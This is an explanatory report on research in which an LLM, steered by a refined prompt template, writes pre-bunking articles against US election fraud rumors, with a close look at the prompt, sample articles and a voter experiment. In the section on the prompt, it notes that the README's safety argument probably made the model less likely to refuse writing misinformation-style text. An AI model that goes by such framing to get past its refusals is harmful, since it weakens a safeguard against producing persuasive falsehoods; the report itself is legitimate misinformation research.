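# The Caltech AI Tool for Pre-bunking Election Rumors

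## What is pre-bunking, and why use AI for it?

Pre-bunking means warning people about a false claim, and refuting it, before they encounter it. Four researchers from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) and the University of Cambridge reported that a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write responses to instructions, can write such warnings about false election rumors. Their paper, *Towards scalable AI-assisted pre-bunking of election misinformation*, appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in August 2026 (volume 13, issue 8). Caltech announced the work on 27 August in *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026). Savat (2026) gave a fuller account on 14 October, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*.

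The team ran its experiment on 4,293 registered US voters before the 2024 presidential election. Voters first read either a short AI-written pre-bunk or an unrelated text, then a persuasive article endorsing the rumor. Those who had read the pre-bunk believed the rumor less, and a smaller difference remained a week later. The pre-bunks also modestly offset the fall in confidence in national election administration, according to the abstract in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*.

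### Inoculation theory

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, developed the theory behind these articles in the early 1960s, using vaccination as an analogy. A vaccine exposes the body to a virus too weak to make it ill, and the body builds defenses against the stronger virus. McGuire thought that people who saw a weak version of the argument against their belief, and then saw it refuted, would similarly be better able to resist the full argument when they heard it.

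McGuire's early experiments with his colleague Papageorgis dealt with cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear anyone attack them. People who hold a truism are badly prepared to defend it, a bit like a healthy person raised in a germ-free house is badly prepared for infection. Some participants got extra arguments for the truism, while others saw arguments against it together with a detailed refutation. The refutations gave considerable protection against a later attack, and the supporting arguments gave much less. McGuire thought this was because people have little motivation to study the defense of something obvious.

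*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, a review of inoculation and health attitudes, divides inoculation into two components. The first is threat, a person's recognition that their view is open to attack, which motivates them to prepare. The second is a refutation provided before the attack, which gives them arguments to use against it. The Caltech team's pre-bunks deliver both in three steps. They warn readers that someone may try to mislead them, present a weakened dose of the rumor in a brief and exaggerated form, and immediately refute it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate study that followed much the same order. Researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate, gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation, and only then showed them a full dose of it. The inoculation partly protected them.

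It is less clear how much the forewarning contributes. *Vaccination against misinformation* treats the feeling of threat as necessary but not sufficient. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* gives a slightly different reading, in which threat may work as a threshold, so that a message needs enough of it but does not necessarily gain from more. On this reading, a message can also produce threat without an explicit warning, by raising and refuting a counterargument. The Caltech experiment compared whole pre-bunks with an unrelated text, so it did not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the facts.

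### Pre-bunking and debunking

Debunking, the more familiar practice, corrects a false claim after people have met it, as fact-checkers do. Its main weakness is that people can read a correction and still rely on the falsehood afterwards, which psychologists call the continued influence of misinformation. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), the Caltech team's second paper, ranks this problem above an older worry that a correction backfires by repeating the false claim. More recent research has questioned how often corrections backfire, so the case for pre-bunking does not depend on that worry.

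*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* supports the same case with a field study about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People who already suspected the US government's motives were less likely to believe false claims about the war after those claims were retracted. This finding is a correlation, and suspicious people may differ from trusting ones in other ways. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports more direct evidence that inoculation itself reduces the continued influence effect.

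Pre-bunking has its own weakness because someone has to spot the rumor early and warn people before they hear it. This is close to impossible for a story that has circulated since 2020. A pre-bunk on voter fraud will usually reach people before the next article about it but long after the first, so pre-bunking is harder to distinguish from debunking in practice than by definition.

Some pre-bunks refute a particular claim, while others teach people to recognize a manipulation technique in any claim. The biggest campaigns so far have taught people to recognize techniques. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested three short videos about scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking material out of context. The videos came from a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024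 EU elections. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) put the total reach of Google's pre-bunking videos in the hundreds of millions, but say researchers know little about how well the approach works on platforms where people scroll past quickly.

A video about scapegoating stays relevant when a new rumor appears, but it doesn't explain why a candidate's lead shrank overnight. The Caltech tool writes pre-bunks that give the relevant facts about specific claims, so each rumor needs a new article.

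### Who believes election rumors, and why researchers worry

An election rumor is an unverified story about how people vote or how officials count the votes. The rumors the Caltech team works on are false, but some start from a real observation. For example, reported results often move toward one party in the days after an election, which is known as the blue shift, and an observer may mistake this for fraud. *American Views About Election Fraud in 2024* (Linegar and Alvarez, 2024) cites research that traces the shift to when ballots are returned, processed and counted. It also notes that two decades of research have found no evidence of significant fraud in contemporary national elections.

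Many voters think election fraud happens at least occasionally. Linegar and Alvarez asked 2,211 registered voters in the summer of 2024 about ten kinds of fraud, and between 32% and 43% called each kind common or occasional, with mail-ballot fraud ranking highest. For voting by non-citizens, the figure was 40%, compared with 34% in a similar survey in 2016. These figures combine people who think fraud "occurs occasionally" with people who think it is very common, and someone could hold the milder view without doubting any election result. But 46% of US adults agreed with a stronger statement, that non-citizens cast large numbers of fraudulent ballots, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Reuters (2026) published in April.

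The averages hide a very large gap between the parties. The table adds figures from two other surveys, one by the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute (2025) and one in Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026). Pew's party figures include independents who lean toward a party.

| Share who agree | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Source |
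|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens cast large numbers of fraudulent ballots | 82% | 38% | 18% | Reuters |
| The 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump | 63% | 21% | 9% | Reuters |
| Voting machines in 2020 were rigged for Joe Biden | 55% | – | 7% | Karsh Institute |
| "No ineligible voters are permitted to vote" describes US elections at least somewhat well | 37% | – | 79% | Pew Research Center |

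Linegar and Alvarez found that belief in conspiracy theories unrelated to elections predicted belief in election fraud about as strongly as party did. Republicans endorsed about 1.4 more of the ten kinds of fraud than otherwise similar Democrats. But Republicans who were little inclined to believe conspiracy theories believed in less election fraud than Democrats who were strongly inclined to, although both groups were small.

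*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out that the traditional version of inoculation theory assumes people begin with an accurate belief, which the message then defends. Many Republicans in the Caltech experiment had no accurate belief to defend, so a pre-bunk had to correct a false belief, much as a debunk does. Before reading anything, participants rated how true they thought a false rumor was from 0 to 10, a measure this report calls rumor confidence. Republicans averaged about 7.3, independents 4.6 and Democrats 2.6, according to *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, a set of conference slides by Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2025).

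Belief in election fraud can do harm even when the fraud is not happening. Linegar and Alvarez think it highly likely, based on earlier research, that people who see fraud as common are less inclined to take part in elections and to trust them. In their chatbot paper, Linegar and colleagues describe a loop in which belief in fraud lowers confidence in the institutions, and low confidence may in turn make the next fraud claim easier to accept. Their 2025 slides also list harm to the peaceful transfer of power.

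The evidence on turnout is more reassuring than that list suggests, because people seem able to believe that fraud is widespread elsewhere and still vote. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats were generally confident that their own ballots would be counted. Kelly Rader, research director of the nonpartisan States United Democracy Center, told Reuters that this kind of personal confidence is closely tied to turnout.

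Confidence in elections also doesn't depend only on whether people believe rumors. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans who expected that year's elections to be fair and accurate rose from 47% in July 2024 to 55% in July 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 77% to 58%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. Political scientists have long known of a "winner effect", in which voters on the winning side trust the election more once they know the result. Yet views on whether ineligible people vote, and the party gap in those views, have hardly changed since 2018. If a change in the party in power can shift confidence this much while beliefs about fraud stay the same, persuading people that one rumor is false may do little for their confidence in elections generally.

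### The expert bottleneck

Betsy Sinclair, one of the paper's authors, told Caltech that researchers have agreed for years that pre-bunking works. Producing enough of it is difficult because a human expert traditionally writes a pre-bunk for each new rumor. The article has to state the false claim clearly enough that readers will recognize it later, but not so well that it spreads the rumor. Mitchell Linegar, the lead author, said that getting the model to "distill and weaken the claims without repeating them verbatim" took a lot of iteration.

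LLMs have made fiction "easier and cheaper to produce", in Sinclair's words, while verified information remains expensive. During a short election season, an expert who needs days to write one careful article will struggle to keep up with people who can put out a new rumor every hour.

The team refined a set of instructions for the LLM, called the prompt template, until they were satisfied with the article it produced for a single rumor. They then reused the template for other rumors. Linegar told Caltech that these later articles work as well without an editor. If so, answering each additional rumor takes almost no extra work.

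However, the LLM saves effort only in the writing. The template needs verified facts as an input, and in the experiment those came from a federal agency's fact sheet. Somebody still has to establish what is true about a new rumor before the LLM can refute it, so the tool doesn't reduce the expensive half of Sinclair's comparison. It should help most with variations on old rumors, such as dead people on the voter rolls, where officials have already published the answer. It is harder to use against a rumor about something that happened at one polling place that morning.

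### The team and the history of the paper

Linegar worked on countering political misinformation as a doctoral student of R. Michael Alvarez at Caltech and is now a postdoctoral researcher at WashU. Alvarez, a professor of political and computational social science, co-directs the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project. Sinclair, who earned her doctorate at Caltech in 2007, chairs the political science department at WashU. The fourth author, Sander van der Linden, is a social psychologist at Cambridge and a leading researcher on pre-bunking. He also co-authored both 2026 papers on technique videos, so the evidence for the different forms of pre-bunking comes partly from the same researcher.

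The John Randolph Haynes and Dora Haynes Foundation, which takes a particular interest in Los Angeles, funded the research through a grant to Caltech. After the 2026 midterms, Alvarez and an official from the county elections office discussed false rumors and Los Angeles voters on the foundation's podcast. The episode appears on the foundation's *Election Misinformation in the Age of AI* page.

The pre-bunking work is also part of Linegar's doctoral thesis, *On (Mis)Information* (2026). The thesis also includes surveys of who believes election misinformation and a later experiment with 4,338 voters on "pre-bolstering", which means defending trust in an institution before rumors can undermine it.

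The paper took nearly two years to reach the journal, and its title changed twice on the way. According to PromptLayer's *Can AI Stop Election Misinformation?* (2024), the first preprint came out on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. Its title was *Prebunking Elections Rumors: Artificial Intelligence Assisted Interventions Increase Confidence in American Elections*, which the team still used for its conference slides in February 2025. By June 2025 the title had become *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation: Protecting Confidence Against False Election Narratives*. The journal title replaced "generalizable" with "scalable" and omitted "confidence".

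Moving away from the phrase "increase confidence" fits the data. In the February 2025 slides, average confidence in the national election fell in both groups after participants read the article endorsing the rumor. It fell less among those who had read a pre-bunk, so the pre-bunks raised confidence only relative to the other group. The June 2025 abstract still described increased confidence in election integrity and a defense against false narratives "across all domains". The journal's abstract instead describes the pre-bunks as offsetting declines, limits the conclusion to election integrity, and leaves public health and climate to future work.

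## How does the tool write a pre-bunking article?

The Caltech tool is a set of instructions for an existing LLM, so nobody had to train a new model. In the 2024 experiment, Linegar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic. They put what they knew about writing pre-bunks into a prompt template in plain English. A short program inserted each rumor into the template, and the model returned a complete article.

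Because the tool uses a prompt template rather than a custom-trained model, it is easy to switch models. For their second experiment, later that year, Linegar and colleagues kept the same prompt structure and switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, the template only partly determines the article. Different models may follow the same instructions more or less faithfully, and so may the same model on different attempts.

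### What goes into the prompt

The model received six pieces of text:

1. a background text on the project, under the title README (programmers' usual name for a file that explains a project)
2. a task description, with the format of the article and seven guidelines
3. an example of a finished pre-bunk
4. the rumor, in a single sentence
5. a rumor article
6. official facts about how elections work

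In the README, the team explained inoculation and argued at some length that the exercise was safe because the false claims would be exaggerated and immediately refuted. Besides explaining the task, this passage probably made the LLM less likely to refuse, since LLMs often refuse requests to write political misinformation.

An LLM can pick up a pattern from an example in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. The researchers gave it an example pre-bunking article and told it to match the style and organization but change the context to fit the new rumor. This saved them from having to describe every feature of a pre-bunking article.

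The articles for all five rumors came from Breitbart, a right-wing news website, because the team wanted to keep differences in writing style small. Participants in the experiment later read the same articles. This gave the tool an advantage it would not have in practice, because the model had already processed the exact text its pre-bunk was supposed to protect people against. An election office would have to work from the first version of a rumor it found, and voters might then see a different one. If a claim spread only as a video, someone would have to transcribe or summarize it before putting it into the template.

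The facts came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps states protect their election systems. Its web page *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality*, no longer online, had more than 25 entries about what happens before, on and after election day. Each entry paired a rumor with a one-sentence "reality", followed by an explanation and a list of laws and official sources. The topics ranged from dead voters and drop boxes to the story that poll workers handed out Sharpies to spoil ballots. The archived copy that the team cites dates from January 2025, five months after the experiment, but the Spanish edition from July 2024, *Seguridad Electoral Rumor vs Realidad*, already had the entries on voter lists and mail ballots.

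The entry on the blue shift shows how the model used this material. CISA explained that election-night totals are unofficial, that no state requires certification that night, and that officials may count and report different kinds of ballots in different orders. The model kept the point about the order of counting and left out certification. It also added that mail ballots in some areas lean Democratic while election-day votes often lean Republican, which CISA's entry did not mention. This addition is useful because it explains why the order of counting would move the totals toward one party.

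Other additions are harder to trace. Two of the five pre-bunks contain local figures, one from a recount in Maricopa County, Arizona, and the other from Georgia's hand recount of 5 million ballots. These figures are very unlikely to have come from the CISA page, which CISA said was not meant to address claims about particular jurisdictions. They came either from other material in the prompt or from the model's training data. Giving an LLM verified facts therefore does not confine it to those facts, and anyone checking a pre-bunk has to check every number in it.

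### Refining the prompt on one rumor

The team developed the template using a single rumor, that voter fraud is widespread enough to decide elections. They gave the model the rumor article, the facts and a first version of the instructions, and it produced a draft. Reviewers experienced in writing pre-bunks read the draft, then the researchers edited the instructions and generated a new draft. They repeated this process until the reviewers were satisfied.

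The method is reusable because the researchers corrected the instructions as well as the draft. If a draft repeats a false claim so faithfully that it might persuade someone, rewriting the sentence improves only that article, but an instruction to keep the false claim short and exaggerated should also improve every later one.

Linegar and colleagues call the final version Prompt\* and used it to produce the pre-bunks for all five rumors in the study. Besides voter fraud, the rumors were that voter rolls are full of ineligible people, that hackers changed the results, that late shifts in the count are a sign of cheating, and that voting machines and other voting methods were insecure or used to commit fraud. Only the voter-fraud article went through the review cycle.

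The revisions stopped when experts liked the result. Ordinary readers didn't compare drafts during this process, so the template reflects what specialists believe makes a good pre-bunk. The experiment on voters then tested the finished articles, so it can show that they worked but not which of the instructions mattered.

### The three parts and the guidelines

Every pre-bunk consists of a forewarning, a weakened dose that imitates a false news story, and a refutation. The five articles open with the same two sentences, beginning "Politically motivated actors often attempt to manipulate public opinion about elections".

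The first three of the seven guidelines concern the dose, the part that could do harm. The researchers limited it to two or three sentences and told the model to follow it immediately with the refutation, so that no reader was left with an unanswered claim. They also asked for general language instead of names, places and exact numbers. A pre-bunk about an unnamed state still applies when the next version of the rumor is about Georgia instead of New Jersey. In the README, they also justified the general language on ethical grounds, because the method should not target particular people or groups.

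The dose should also be emotional and exaggerated. The emotional language shows readers what manipulative writing looks like, and the exaggeration makes the claim easier to recognize as false.

In the refutation, the model had to switch to clear, factual language and give the scale of every statistic, showing how small any real discrepancy is compared with the total number of votes. This is sensible because most people who hear about 2,000 suspicious records don't know whether that is a lot. However, the guideline is written for small discrepancies, so if officials found a large one, the model would still have to play it down.

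The remaining guidelines were to point out common tactics (appeals to emotion, complicated-sounding analyses, grainy videos offered as proof), to stress how rare fraud is and how many safeguards exist, and to encourage readers to check what they hear. The researchers also told the model that the goal was to protect readers against tactics, and "not to focus on specific events or claims". That instruction is a bit odd for a tool whose selling point is that it answers specific rumors. In practice, the articles include a few facts about the rumor in the middle and general advice on spotting manipulation at the end.

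The model followed these guidelines loosely. Only the voter-rolls dose stays within three sentences, while the hacking and blue-shift doses run to five. The researchers had mentioned grainy videos as a tactic for the refutation to address, but the model made them part of the invented story in the hacking article's weakened dose. According to the README, every false example would also carry a clear label saying it was made up. The articles tell readers that the claims are false or misleading, but only after the dose, and they never say that the team's model invented the news story.

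The voter-fraud article departs furthest from the template, even though it is the one the reviewers worked on. Its dose uses a real episode and real names. Republicans in the Arizona Senate hired a company called Cyber Ninjas to review the 2020 ballots in Maricopa County, and its chief executive suggested that tens of thousands of mail ballots had no supporting record. The refutation cites the company's own recount, which gave Joe Biden 99 more votes and Donald Trump 261 fewer, and gives these changes as 0.0017% of the county's votes. With 2.1 million ballots, 360 votes are about 0.017%, so the printed figure is ten times too small. The correct figure would have supported the argument just as well, but a hostile reader could use the mistake to dismiss the whole article.

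### A worked example: the voter-rolls rumor

The voter-rolls article follows the template most closely. Its source is a Breitbart story about a review of New Jersey's voter rolls by the Public Interest Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group. The group found 2,398 registered voters with birth dates in 1917 or earlier, which would make them 105 or older. The story adds other complaints about voter rolls in New Jersey and elsewhere. It leaves readers to conclude that people voted illegally under the 2,398 names, but gives no example of anyone doing so.

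The table shows what the model did with the main claims.

| Subject | Rumor article | Weakened dose | Refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very old voters | 2,398 registrants in New Jersey aged 105 or older | Over 10,000 in "Midwest State" aged 150 or older | Officials use placeholder birth dates; 2,000 odd records among 5 million are 0.04% |
| Duplicates | 8,239 duplicate registrations | Duplicates, with no number | Officials resolve duplicates in routine maintenance |
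| Secrecy | A lawsuit to obtain documents on how the state removes duplicates | Officials are hiding the data to cover up massive fraud | No direct answer; a warning about phrases like "deliberate cover-up" |
| Illegal votes | None reported | Millions of votes from dead or fictitious people swung recent elections | Errors in the rolls are not the same as fraud |
| Non-citizens | Nearly 580 improperly registered in Illinois | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

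The dose keeps the outline of the story but changes or exaggerates the details. It replaces New Jersey with a fictional state, makes the voters 45 years older and four times as numerous, and turns a dispute over documents into a conspiracy. A reader who later sees the Breitbart story should recognize it as a milder version of something they have already seen refuted. But someone who has learned to distrust a claim about 150-year-old voters may instead find a report of 105-year-olds, with an exact count and a named organization behind it, reasonable by comparison.

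The refutation is mainly about placeholder dates. When officials don't know a voter's birth date, they may enter one like January 1, 1900 until they find out, which makes the voter appear to be well over 100. This explanation comes from the CISA page, with a small change. CISA wrote that officials do this "in rare instances", for example with people who registered before modern record-keeping. According to the pre-bunk, the practice is common and "many" registration systems use such dates. Both could be true, because many systems may each have a few such records, but the pre-bunk gives the impression that placeholders explain most of the problem.

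Based on the numbers in the rumor article, placeholder dates seem to account for roughly 900 of the 2,398 very old voters at most. Of the registrations the article lists with placeholder or fictitious dates, 16 had a birth year from 1800 to 1900 and nearly 900 had one from 1901 to 1920. It is more likely that many of the other voters had died and officials had not yet removed them. CISA also explained that there can be a delay between a death and the removal of the record. The pre-bunk says that officials remove dead voters but doesn't mention the delay.

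The argument from scale has a similar gap. The model made up a state with 5 million registered voters and 2,000 records with unusually old birth dates, which is 0.04%. The invented figures are close to New Jersey's count of very old voters. But the Breitbart story also reports more than 33,500 registrations with placeholder or fictitious dates, which would be 0.67% in the same imaginary state. The pre-bunk also calls 0.04% far too small to significantly affect an election. A skeptic could reply that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

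A better reply would be that a dead person's registration can affect the result only if somebody votes in that person's name. CISA explained that this is hard to get away with because it is illegal, officials match signatures and other personal data, and death records make it possible to trace such ballots afterwards. The model had access to a page with this argument but reduced it to a closing remark that occasional errors "don't equate to fraud". An expert editor would probably have put this argument first.

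None of this makes the article false, and readers may well remember little except that there is an innocent explanation for the very old voters. The voter-rolls pre-bunk did well in the experiment. But the article shows that the model can follow the format closely and still use the weaker of two arguments.

### The comparison with mRNA vaccines

In the June 2025 version of the paper, Linegar and colleagues compared their method to mRNA vaccine platforms. For each new vaccine, a manufacturer can keep the same delivery system and production process and change the genetic sequence, which tells cells what piece of the virus to make. In the pre-bunking tool, the README, task description and example stay the same, while the rumor and the rumor article change.

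The comparison describes the workflow quite well. The identical openings and some of the endings show how much carries over from one article to the next. The voter-fraud and voting-machines articles, for example, both end with praise for "dedicated professionals committed to ensuring free and fair elections". The facts fit the comparison less neatly because they belong to neither the fixed nor the changing part. A single CISA page had enough facts for the five rumors in the study, all of which had circulated for years, but a new kind of rumor would need new facts.

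The comparison with vaccines is weaker on reliability. A genetic sequence specifies a protein exactly, but an LLM can insert figures, ignore a length limit or misplace a decimal point, as the voter-fraud article shows. Vaccine makers also test every batch before release, while the Caltech team hopes to skip the equivalent step and let the model write articles for new rumors without further human review.

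The fixed part is also less general than the word "platform" suggests. The README is about false claims of widespread voter fraud, and one of the guidelines is to emphasize how rare such fraud is. Both suit the five election rumors, but someone using the template against a vaccine rumor would have to rewrite them, find a new example article, and then repeat the review that produced Prompt\*. The abstract of the journal version, which WashU reproduces, keeps the phrase "stable template structure" but drops the mRNA comparison and makes clear that the template becomes stable only after human review.

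### The public demonstration

The team has put a version of the tool on its ElectionBot website, where anyone can try it. According to Caltech, the tool drafts pre-bunks from trusted factual material, and the team hopes election officials and other public communicators will use the method when they see a rumor starting to spread. The website is older than the published paper. Linegar and colleagues gave its address to a conference audience in February 2025 and invited people to try the chatbot from their second experiment.

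Neither Caltech nor the journal abstract names the LLM behind the demonstration. It may well be newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer model would probably write more fluently and make fewer arithmetic mistakes. The August 2024 results apply only to five articles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with one version of the template. Drafts from the website today come from the same method, but nobody has tested them on voters.

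## How was the tool tested on voters?

Linegar and colleagues tested the five pre-bunks in an online survey that the polling company YouGov ran in August 2024, three months before the presidential election. Each participant read an article by the LLM and then one from Breitbart, and answered questions about elections before and after reading. YouGov repeated the questions a week or more later.

In the paper, Linegar and colleagues put the pre-bunk before the rumor. Caltech's announcement gives the opposite order, which would have tested debunking.

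### What participants did

The survey began with baseline questions about participants' age, education, party and ideology, and how closely they followed politics. Participants also answered questions on populist attitudes and on conspiracy theories unrelated to elections, and took an eight-question test of how well they could tell real news from fake. They then rated how true they found each of five false rumors and five facts about elections, and how confident they were that officials would count ballots accurately in the coming election.

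The survey software then randomly assigned each participant to one of the five rumors, and to either the pre-bunk against that rumor or the placebo. 2,165 people got a pre-bunk and 2,128 got the placebo.

For example, someone assigned the voter-rolls rumor and a pre-bunk read the LLM's article about placeholder birth dates, then the Breitbart story about very old voters in New Jersey. Someone assigned the same rumor and the placebo read about remote work before the Breitbart story. Both then answered the questions about rumors and election confidence again.

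The baseline questions included the rumors, so every participant had read a short version of the claim before reading a pre-bunk against it. Some people probably also remembered their first answer and stuck to it, which would make any effect look smaller.

### The five rumors and their articles

The table lists each rumor, the subject of its Breitbart article and the number of participants in each group.

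| Rumor | What it claims | Subject of the rumor article | Pre-bunk | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter fraud | Illegal voting, for example by non-citizens or by mail, is common enough to decide elections | Witnesses at a hearing that Donald Trump's lawyers held in Arizona | 403 | 431 |
| Voter rolls | The lists of registered voters are full of ineligible people, and officials may have counted votes in their names | Very old and duplicate registrations in New Jersey | 458 | 418 |
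| Hacking | Someone broke into voting machines or counting systems and changed the results unnoticed | Researchers' doubts about new voting machines from two manufacturers | 412 | 436 |
| Blue shift | Results that change in the days after an election are a sign of cheating | A legal analyst's reaction to reports of a batch of 120,000 votes, all for Joe Biden | 456 | 431 |
| Voting machines | Certain voting methods or machines are insecure, or someone used them for fraud | Software problems in Michigan and Georgia | 436 | 412 |

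The rumors cover more than the articles do. For example, the voting-machines rumor also includes mail ballots and drop boxes, while its article is almost entirely about one company's software. A reader could find the article convincing and still see no reason to change their mind about drop boxes.

Using a single outlet kept the writing style similar, but it didn't make the articles equally persuasive. Linegar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some rumors may matter more to people than others. Breitbart also writes for conservative readers, so its stories may do little to persuade Democrats.

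The team lightly edited the articles so that the average reader, at 250 words a minute, would need two to three minutes. The short length presumably helped people finish them, which matters in an online survey because nobody can check how carefully participants read.

### Why the comparison group read about remote work

Giving the comparison group a placebo text before the rumor article makes the two groups' experience more alike. The researchers could instead have given that group nothing to read. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* describes an experiment in four EU countries in which the control group received no message. With that design, the group that reads the warning also spends longer on the survey, and may be more tired or more attentive by the time it reaches the misinformation.

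The team produced the placebo by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet one of the finished pre-bunks and asking for a similar article about how remote work affects city planning. The model copied the form closely. The placebo opens with an exaggerated claim, that 70% of downtown office buildings are now vacant, and then corrects it in a list of facts. It ends with advice to look for data from reputable sources and to be wary of "oversimplified or sensationalized narratives".

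The placebo is therefore almost a pre-bunk itself, on a subject unrelated to elections. This makes the test stricter in one way, because if general advice about sensational claims helps people resist a rumor, the comparison group got some of that help too. The experiment would then understate the full effect of a pre-bunk. The difference between the groups mostly reflects the pre-bunk's election content.

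### Who took part

Between 7 and 14 August, YouGov surveyed 4,293 registered voters from its panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. Of these voters, 55% said they paid attention to politics most of the time. WashU's copy of the journal abstract gives the same number of participants and two-wave design.

YouGov selected participants to resemble US registered voters, then weighted their answers so that people from underrepresented groups counted for more. The weights accounted for gender, age, race, education, votes in 2020 and 2022, and the party each person had named before November 2022. Weighting raised the share of Republicans from about 32% to 36%. The weights ranged from 0.1 to 6, with an average of 1.

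Weighting matters less here than in an opinion poll because random assignment should make the pre-bunk and placebo groups alike, even if the sample as a whole is a bit unusual. The weights help estimate the average effect across the electorate, but they can't correct for everything that sets panel members apart from other voters, such as a willingness to read two political articles in a row.

Between 21 and 26 August, 3,520 of the participants (82%) took the follow-up survey. There is no sign that dropout distorted the results, as it could have if, say, people annoyed by a pre-bunk had refused to come back. The return rate was 82.4% among those who had read a pre-bunk and 81.5% among those who had read the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. People aged 65 and over returned more often than people under 30, but the mix of ages, parties and education levels stayed similar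 in the two groups.

The team says it recontacted participants after one week, but many waited longer. The gap could be as short as seven days, for someone who took the first survey on its last day and the second on its first day, or as long as 19 days. Judging by the midpoints of the two survey periods, a typical gap was probably closer to two weeks. Any effect that remained at recontact had therefore lasted somewhat longer than the team's description suggests.

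### What the researchers measured

The experiment has two main outcomes, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Rumor confidence is measured for the assigned rumor. National election confidence is how sure a participant is that officials will count ballots across the country accurately.

Participants also answered the confidence question about their own ballot and about ballots in their county. According to the chatbot paper by Linegar and colleagues, researchers settled nearly two decades ago on asking people separately about their own vote and about votes at higher levels. This is useful because many people trust the count of their own ballot but believe there is fraud elsewhere, as the polls described earlier show.

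The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between people who read a pre-bunk and people who read the placebo. To estimate it, the team used a regression, a statistical method that separates the contribution of several factors to an outcome. In simplified form:

score afterwards = constant + (treatment effect × group) + (b × baseline score) + other characteristics

Here "group" is 1 for a pre-bunk and 0 for the placebo, and b measures how closely people's later scores follow their earlier ones. The other characteristics include age, education, party, ideology and belief in conspiracy theories. The regressions for the first survey use about 4,084 people instead of 4,293, probably mostly because about 4% of participants didn't state an ideology. Linegar and colleagues report that the results hold without these characteristics.

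Because the study randomly assigned voters to the pre-bunk or placebo group, any difference between the groups larger than chance would normally produce can be attributed to the pre-bunk. In an ordinary survey, people who had read pre-bunks might believe fewer rumors because they already trusted election officials. The two groups started out very close, with average baseline rumor confidence of 4.85 in the pre-bunk group and 4.89 in the placebo group.

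Chance can still produce uneven groups, especially among smaller sets of people. Before reading anything, 49.3% of Republicans in the pre-bunk group rated their national election confidence above 5, compared with 44.1% of Republicans in the placebo group. Comparing only the answers given after the articles would attribute this existing difference to the pre-bunks. Including the baseline score in the regression largely removes this problem and makes the estimates more precise.

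Each rumor has about a fifth of the participants, so the margin of error for a single rumor is more than twice as wide as for all five combined. The main results therefore pool the five rumors.

### What the team preregistered

The team preregistered the experiment, filing a public, dated record of its hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. This makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and then present the most flattering one as if they had planned it all along. The numbering changed between the preregistration and the June 2025 version of the paper, so the table matches the two sets of numbers.

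| Preregistered hypothesis | In the June 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| H1: a pre-bunk lowers confidence in the assigned rumor | Reported as H1 |
| H2: it lowers confidence in all the rumors | Left out for space |
| H3: it raises confidence that votes will be counted accurately | Reported as H2 |
| H4: it raises confidence in true election facts and lowers confidence in rumors | Reported as H3 |
| H5: it has less effect on people who start out believing more rumors | Left out for space |
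| H6: its effect may vary with partisanship and other factors | Results by party reported |

The two omitted hypotheses are among the more interesting ones. If a pre-bunk against one rumor also weakened belief in the others, election officials would need far fewer articles. It would also help to know whether people who already believe many rumors change their minds less, since a campaign would most want to reach them. Lack of space is a slightly odd reason for omitting these hypotheses, given that the supplement has 34 tables and 18 figures.

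The hypothesis about confidence left the researchers some freedom to choose which of three survey questions would be the main test. It concerned participants' confidence that "their votes" would be counted accurately, which sounds closest to the question about a person's own ballot. The main result uses the question about ballots across the country, and the supplement reports the answers about own and county ballots. Linegar and colleagues say they follow the questionnaire attached to the preregistration where the two disagree. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which question should be the main test.

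The team did not preregister two analyses that feature prominently in the paper, one of which is the breakdown by party. The preregistration listed partisanship among the factors to examine but did not set out these analyses. This seems a minor departure, since most readers would ask about party first.

The other is the comparison between the pre-bunk that experts helped refine and the four that the LLM wrote alone. This gap is more serious because Linegar and colleagues rely on the comparison in their journal abstract to argue that election offices can save human effort. In their conference slides, they describe random assignment to human-assisted and purely AI-written articles, but only the voter fraud article was human-assisted, so participants who got it also got a different rumor from everyone else.

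### What the design cannot show

No participant read a pre-bunk that a human expert had written from scratch. The experiment can show that the LLM's articles work better than an unrelated text, but not whether they work better or worse than an expert's. Linegar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this directly.

Every participant also read a rumor article. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, by contrast, one of six groups read an article that wasn't misleading, which gave the researchers a baseline without the misinformation. Without such a group, the Caltech experiment can't show how much of a rumor article's damage a pre-bunk prevents. The change in the placebo group gives a rough idea, but it mixes the effect of the article with the effect of answering the same question twice.

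The missing group also matters in practice. Many readers of an election office's pre-bunk will never come across the rumor itself, so the weakened version in the pre-bunk might be the first they hear of it. The experiment can't show whether these readers would end up better or worse informed than if the office had said nothing.

The age of the rumors is another limit. Four of the five articles concern the 2020 election, and the New Jersey story dates from about 2022. Many participants probably had settled views on these claims, and such views may be harder to change than beliefs about a new rumor.

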